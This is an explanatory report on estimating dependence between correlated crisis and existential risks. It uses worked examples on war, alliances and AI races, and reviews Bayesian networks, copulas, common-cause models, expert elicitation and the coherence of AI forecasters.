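In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers how to compare *existential risks*, dangers that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. He says a risk usually matters by how much it adds to the total risk, which depends on how much it overlaps with other risks. Removing a risk achieves less if another disaster would have happened anyway.

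According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". For anyone who doesn't know how strong the correlation is, he suggests calculating the answer for independent risks, fully correlated risks, and risks that overlap as little as possible, to see how much the conclusions change. The next table does this for the invented example and includes a row for severity as a common cause. The last two columns give the fall in the chance of at least one disaster, in percentage points.

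| How war and a broken alliance are related | Chance of at least one | Fall if nobody goes to war | Fall if no alliance breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 3.88% | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| Independent | 3.85% | 0.95 | 2.87 |
| Severity as a common cause | 3.72% | 0.82 | 2.74 |
| Every war comes with a broken alliance | 2.90% | 0.00 | 1.92 |

Positive correlation therefore lowers both the total risk and the value of removing one risk. In the last row, preventing every war would not reduce the total risk, because an alliance would still break in each of those crises. Preventing broken alliances reduces the total more than preventing wars does in every row, so this ranking doesn't depend on the correlation.

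The table assumes that preventing one disaster doesn't change the chance of the other. If wars cause alliances to break, preventing a war also saves some alliances, so the correlation makes prevention more valuable. It is therefore important to know why two risks are correlated before deciding which to work on.

Working on a common cause can achieve more than removing either disaster. If governments could keep half of the severe crises contained, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 3.72 to 2.46 per cent, and the chance of both would roughly halve, which is a greater gain than preventing every war. Ord applies similar reasoning to war between great powers, which makes many other dangers worse. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. That is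 about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks in his book. Both of his estimates are judgements, but the argument would still hold if the total were much smaller.

Even when two risks are independent, the value of reducing one can also depend on the size of the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent is better than raising the second to 80 per cent. Humanity must survive both catastrophes, so its overall chance is 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6 per cent, with the first improvement and 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2 per cent, with the second.

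People don't reason well about the chance of several outcomes together. In one experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem didn't remove the error.

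The effect is much weaker when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the study, a reader argued that for risks of 10 per cent or less, one can just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed, and calculated that if the chances of survival are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only about 10 per cent more than the same improvement to the higher one. Elga added that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*. War and a broken alliance are both unlikely enough for simple addition to work, provided they are nearly independent.

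A bigger problem for the four branches is that the total counts every outcome equally. *Total existential risk* explains that the measure assumes the risks differ in probability but not in severity. That is usually reasonable for existential catastrophes, which all destroy nearly everything of value, but not for the four branches. In the earlier estimates, a faster AI race is ten times as likely as a war, so a government that tried only to reduce the chance of at least one rare outcome would spend most of its effort on the race. It would also try to prevent a treaty. To choose sensibly, the government has to judge how good or bad each combination of outcomes would be and compare packages of policies by their effect on the combinations. For existential risks, Elga and colleagues similarly recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, because people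 choose poorly when they compare one policy at a time.

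## Which models of dependence suit this problem, and where do they fail?

To compare how policies affect combinations of outcomes, a government needs a model of how those outcomes depend on one another. Analysts mostly use three families of model, none of which was designed for political crises.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A diagram of causes, with conditional probabilities for each event | The probability of any combination, before or after new evidence | The diagram has the right arrows and no loops |
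| Common-cause failure model | Each component's failure rate, and the fraction of failures with a shared cause | The chance that several components fail together | A shared cause disables all the components at once |
| Copula | A separate distribution for each quantity, and a rule for joining them | A joint distribution, including the chance of several extremes at once | The joining rule still holds in the extremes |

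### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is an event or condition, and each arrow is a direct influence. An event's *parents* are the nodes with arrows leading into it. Each event has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its parents' states. The worked example with severe and contained crises is a small network, with arrows from severity to war and to a broken alliance. With no arrow between them, war and a broken alliance are independent once we know the severity.

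The main advantage of a network is that we can update it on evidence about any node. If we use the earlier estimates and make blame the only parent of each branch, learning only that a war has started raises the chance that leaders had blamed a hostile state from 20 to 53 per cent. The chance of a faster AI race then rises from about 30 to 40 per cent, and the chance of a treaty falls from about 6 to 4 per cent.

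A network also needs fewer probabilities than a full list of combinations. Three kinds of blame, two levels of severity and four yes-or-no branches make 96 combinations, so a full list needs 95 probabilities (the last one follows from the rest). If severity affects blame and both affect every branch, the network needs 29. An arrow from war to the treaty adds six.

But the tables grow quickly with the number of parents. An event with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. A common shortcut, the "noisy-OR" rule, needs only one number per parent, but it assumes that each cause can produce the event alone and that the causes don't interfere with one another. The rule might suit several kinds of quarrel that could each break an alliance, but it can't represent a war that blocks a treaty.

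Networks can't contain loops either. A war can speed up the AI race and a faster race can lead to war, but a standard network can include only one of those arrows. A modeller can include both effects by splitting the race into two nodes, one for each year, with the war in between, but this requires more tables.

Even a single arrow between two events can introduce an error if they are correlated but neither causes the other. *Causal Modeling* (2013), which draws on work in military warning, points out that an expert asked how the first event affects the second will probably say it doesn't, and the correlation then disappears from the model. For example, an expert on alliances might correctly say that AI treaties don't break alliances, but a severe crisis makes both treaties and broken alliances more likely. Adding the common cause as its own node is safer.

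Some rows of a conditional probability table may make no sense. According to *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, experts usually estimate a probability by imagining how the situation would play out, which is hard if the parents' states contradict each other. For example, an expert might have to estimate the chance of a treaty after a crisis that was contained and blamed on criminals but led to a war between the United States and China.

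### Common-cause failure models

Nuclear engineers install backups, but one fire or flood can disable a pump and its backup together. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out almost all of the plant's emergency generators. The *beta-factor model*, the simplest way to allow for this, splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component at once.

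Suppose a foreign ministry has two emergency lines to Beijing. Each fails in 1 per cent of crises, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The chance that both fail is

```
0.1 × 0.01  +  (0.9 × 0.01)²  ≈  0.0011
```

If the failures were independent, the chance of a double failure would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the shared tenth makes one about eleven times as likely. A third line of the same kind would lower the risk of every line failing only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Money for backups is therefore better spent on a line with different weaknesses.

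Engineers estimate the fraction of failures that have a shared cause from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. Governments have no such records for crisis hotlines. The fraction could be much higher during an attack, because an attacker looks for a weakness that both lines share. If half of the failures had a shared cause, both lines would fail in 0.5 per cent of crises.

This model suits safeguards, such as communication lines or the AI systems that several allies use to identify an attacker. It doesn't suit the four branches, because they have very different probabilities and one can prevent another, whereas a shared cause can only make joint failures more likely.

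### Copulas

A *copula* joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. It describes how the ranks of two quantities are related, whatever the distribution of each. For example, it can describe whether a year with very high storm losses tends to have very high flood losses. An analyst can therefore estimate each distribution separately and then choose the copula.

The usual choice, the Gaussian copula, treats the ranks as if they came from two variables with bell-shaped distributions and a chosen correlation. The t copula works as if a shared multiplier occasionally enlarged both quantities at once. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower. The table gives the chance that one quantity is extreme if the other is, with a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas and 4 degrees of freedom for the t.

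| Extreme | If independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit, as the extreme gets rarer | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The last row shows the *tail dependence*. It is zero for any Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, so under that model the very worst cases are almost unrelated. The two copulas look similar in ordinary data, so it is hard to tell from experience which one is right.

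Copulas suit quantities such as deaths or financial losses but add little for yes-or-no outcomes. We could imagine a hidden "pressure for war" that leads to war when it reaches its top 3 per cent, and a similar pressure that breaks an alliance in its top 4 per cent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the chance of both outcomes is 0.7 per cent under a Gaussian copula and about 1.1 per cent under a t copula, compared with 0.12 per cent if they were independent. But nobody can observe these pressures, so nobody can check whether the correlation is 0.5. A copula also leaves out causes, so it can't show whether preventing the war would save the alliance.

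Insurers rely on their customers' losses mostly not coinciding. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions and starts by assuming that customers are independent. With 10,000 independent customers, total costs vary a hundredth as much as one customer's, relative to their average. A correlation of 0.01 between customers would raise that to a tenth. An insurer that covered 10,000 firms running the same AI model would need far larger reserves than if the firms' losses were independent.

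### The warning from 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled American mortgages into securities and sold them in layers. The safest layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together. Suppose a bundle has 100 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the safest layer loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance of a national slump in which 30 per cent of borrowers default, and that fewer default otherwise, so the average stays at 5 per cent. The chance of loss is then about 2 per cent, roughly a million times as high.

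Banks and rating agencies allowed for some dependence, often with a Gaussian copula, but not enough. Nate Silver writes in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated securities of one type a 0.12 per cent chance of failing within five years, and that about 28 per cent failed.

The inputs were at fault as well as the formula. Analysts relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and many lenders had not checked what borrowers earned. The rating agencies also had an incentive to be generous, since the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. In the invented example, an analyst who used the right model but put the chance of a slump at 1 in 1,000 would still judge the safest layer to be twenty times safer than it was. A t copula would have been better than a Gaussian one, but it would not have corrected the default rates.

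### What AI risk modellers do

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events are connected. They propose first mapping how harm could happen, with tools such as event trees, and then estimating the numbers with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. They also warn that the structure of a Bayesian network is a strong assumption and hard to check, and that choosing the right copula is difficult.

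*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two proposals. People behind both proposals helped write the paper. The first models a few representative scenarios in detail, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a bank. Experts estimate how often someone tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is. The second uses a Bayesian network to judge whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has passed a threshold at which a government should act.

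The scenarios are more concrete, but a network represents dependence more naturally. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it, so multiplying the chances of the two steps as if they were independent understates the chance of the attack. Random draws don't correct this unless the modeller links the draws. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modellers do it because the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five uncertain quantities to 45 among ten, and estimating the links could add more uncertainty than it removes.

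The workshop participants doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile with such poor data. They expected the field to need several models side by side. If two models give different estimates of the size of a risk but the same ranking of remedies, a government can act on the ranking.

Sometimes it is better not to rely on a probability at all. Touzet and colleagues describe the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which requires engineers to show that a boat can withstand the accident. The programme doesn't certify boats on probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify those assessments. Banking regulators similarly test banks against severe scenarios without first estimating how likely they are. A foreign ministry could likewise rehearse its response to a war and a broken alliance in the same week.

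### Asking people about dependence

Most of the numbers in any model of the four branches would have to come from people's judgement. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2018) recommends asking experts how the parts of a problem are connected before asking them for numbers. If the experts' description does not fit a Bayesian network, the modeller should choose another kind of diagram.

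Conditional probability is the hardest part for people without statistical training, according to *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009). It recommends plain wording and questions with only one condition. But such questions miss effects that depend on a second condition, for instance if war blocks a treaty in severe crises but makes little difference in contained ones.

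Wording matters too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people were far more likely to combine probabilities correctly when problems used counts of cases instead of percentages. A good question might therefore be, "Imagine 100 crises that lead to a war. In how many would an alliance also break?"

Research on other formats is less helpful here. *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking how strongly two quantities are related and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. That may work for height and weight, but it would be a poor choice for rare events, because even strongly linked rare events can have a correlation close to zero. A systematic review by Werner and colleagues (2017) found very little guidance on eliciting quantities that depend on one another, though there was plenty on eliciting single quantities.

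Experts also need to see what their answers imply. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) lists frequent feedback among the techniques that practitioners broadly agree on. Suppose an expert gives a 3 per cent chance of war, 4 per cent of a broken alliance, 2 per cent of both and 90 per cent of neither. The first three numbers imply a 5 per cent chance of at least one, so the chance of neither should be 95 per cent, not 90.

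An outsider could make money from this mistake. A bet that pays $1 if an event happens costs the event's stated probability in dollars. The outsider buys bets from the forecaster on war, on a broken alliance and on neither, and sells the forecaster a bet on both. Together the bets cost 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.90 − 0.02, or 95 cents, and pay exactly $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is a *Dutch book*, and it exists only if the probabilities contradict one another.

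In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how incoherent AI forecasts are by the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. They asked 15 models for the chances that share prices would move by various amounts. The profit per dollar bet ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. They studied the most coherent model more closely and found that asking about two shares together raised the profit, and that irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it about tenfold.

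A coherence test needs no outcomes, so it is especially useful for events that have never happened. But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still almost certainly be wrong, for example by being certain that every share price will rise by 150 per cent. Across the 15 models, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

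A simpler test for conditional questions is whether the chain rule gives the same joint probability whichever outcome comes first. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this test to groups of four questions and found that GPT-4 failed it badly in 59 to 75 per cent of cases. When the model gave the chances of an event and of its opposite, it made similarly large errors in only about a tenth of cases. Today's models are much better forecasters, but this result suggests that conditional questions need a separate check.

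### "Given" and "because of"

Even a coherent answer can mislead a government that wants to know what its decision would cause. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. One of its staff asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The answers were about 62 per cent with a pause and 8 per cent without one.

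The model's forecast linked a pause with disasters because the same terrible shock would probably lead to both. The forecast gave a pause law only a 1.5 per cent chance and assumed that Congress would pass one so quickly only after such a shock. A politician might take this link to mean that a pause would cause disasters, but that was not the model's reasoning.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in the cases where X happens, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. In the earlier example where severity affected both war and a treaty, the chance of war was 3 per cent overall but 6 per cent given a treaty, because a treaty was a sign of a severe crisis. If an outside mediator could produce a treaty in every crisis, severe or not, the chance of war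 would still be 3 per cent.

FutureSearch suggests that a forecast is more likely to be causal when a specific person makes the decision, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant to a charity can meet all four conditions. An AI treaty probably meets none of them fully, since it needs two governments, relies on secret information, takes a long time to ratify, and usually allows withdrawal.

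A condition can bear on an outcome even if the forecasts with and without it are nearly identical, contrary to the company's guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. In the earlier example, severity made war and a treaty more likely to occur together, while fighting blocked negotiations. At one strength the two effects cancelled exactly, so the forecasts would have been identical despite two strong links.

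### AI forecasters and replayed games

Nobody can rerun history to check what would have followed if a government had acted differently, but researchers can rerun a computer game. Lee, Merrill and Karger do this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade and fight. They copy a saved position, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on. Comparing the new games with unaltered ones shows what the change caused.

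The larger November version of the study, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also tested ordinary conditional forecasts. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each 1,000 times. Twenty-four AI models read a report on the position and forecast later events. Then they learned one fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilisation had lost three cities, and forecast again. The right answer for the second forecast was how often the event occurred in the replays where the fact was true.

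When a fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts were no better after the models were given the fact than before. The typical error was about 34 percentage points. A simple rule that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games had an error of about 25 points, and none of the models beat it.

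Someone who knew each event's true probability and ignored the news would have had an error of only about 12 points, which may be the most useful result for the four branches. In this test, getting the single probabilities right mattered more than allowing for dependence. This may not hold for rare outcomes. Many of the facts had little bearing on the question, some of them deliberately, and the conditional probabilities all lay between 2 and 98 per cent. The models also had little time to reason, and the report left out some of the saved game's contents.

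The models did better when the mechanism was familiar. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored a vaccination campaign, with an average error about a quarter as large. Textbooks explain how vaccines affect epidemics, but nobody has a similar theory of how a cyberattack affects an alliance.

The game results fit an earlier finding. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than the best human forecasters, but they expected it to improve gradually on such questions. A government could use AI models to find contradictions in its experts' answers, but it shouldn't yet rely on the models alone for the conditional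 probabilities.

### A procedure

A small team could estimate the dependence between two branches in a few days. The example here is war and a faster AI race.

1. **Define the outcomes.** Each needs a test and a deadline that an outsider could apply, written down before the crisis.
2. **Name the common causes.** Blame and severity are the obvious ones, and officials would have some idea of both early on. The team should also ask whether one outcome could cause or block the other.
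3. **Elicit the conditional probabilities.** Experts answer separately and in both directions. Suppose they expect a faster race after 50 of every 100 wars. With a 3 per cent chance of war, the chance of both is 1.5 per cent. That implies a war in about 5 of every 100 crises with a faster race. If the experts' direct answer to that question is 20, they need to revise something.
4. **Compare the result with independence and with the bounds.** The bounds are 0 and 3 per cent, and independence gives 0.9. Blame alone raised this to 1.2, so the experts must have another reason for going up to 1.5, perhaps that war increases military spending. If they can't name one, 1.2 is the better estimate.
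5. **Report a range.** War had a range of 1 to 7 per cent. If a faster race follows between 35 and 65 per cent of wars, the chance of both lies between about 0.4 and 4.6 per cent.
6. **Update after each incident.** The shares of blame were 20, 30 and 50 per cent. If we give them the weight of ten past crises, one more crisis caused by a friendly country's company changes them to about 18, 27 and 55, and the chance of war falls from 3.0 to 2.8 per cent.

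One incident should therefore change little unless it disproves an assumption. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that updates should be made in response to new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed timetable.

### When a small tree is enough

A tree that splits only on blame needs 14 numbers: two for the shares of blame and twelve for the four branches. Adding severity raises the total to 29, and then adding leaders' beliefs about AI raises it to 59. If all the numbers come from the same few experts, the extra ones may be more guesswork than knowledge. The small tree is better when data are scarce, leaders have to understand the model within an hour, and a larger tree would lead to the same decision.

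A richer model is worth using when two effects oppose each other, as with war and a treaty, or when evidence arrives piece by piece during a crisis. It can also be worthwhile if dependence determines whether the government buys something expensive, such as the second crisis team considered earlier.

Neither kind of model could be tested on the joint outcomes. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, only 0.16 per cent of crises led to both a war and a broken alliance. At that rate, it would take about 430 independent crises to have an even chance of seeing at least one such case. Average accuracy scores wouldn't help much either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster who answers 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5 per cent base rate. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve the average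 Brier score only from about 0.149 to 0.125.

Researchers can test the individual links more easily. They could run a crisis game in which they assign blame at random and keep everything else the same. If blaming a hostile state raised the share of teams that chose force from 20 to 50 per cent, about 40 games of each version would usually be enough to detect the effect. RAND ran four games. Researchers could also use records of real cyberattacks to check whether accusations lead to responses milder than force, such as sanctions or expelled diplomats, which happen often enough to count. If blame made no difference to those responses, the small tree would be branching on the wrong variable.
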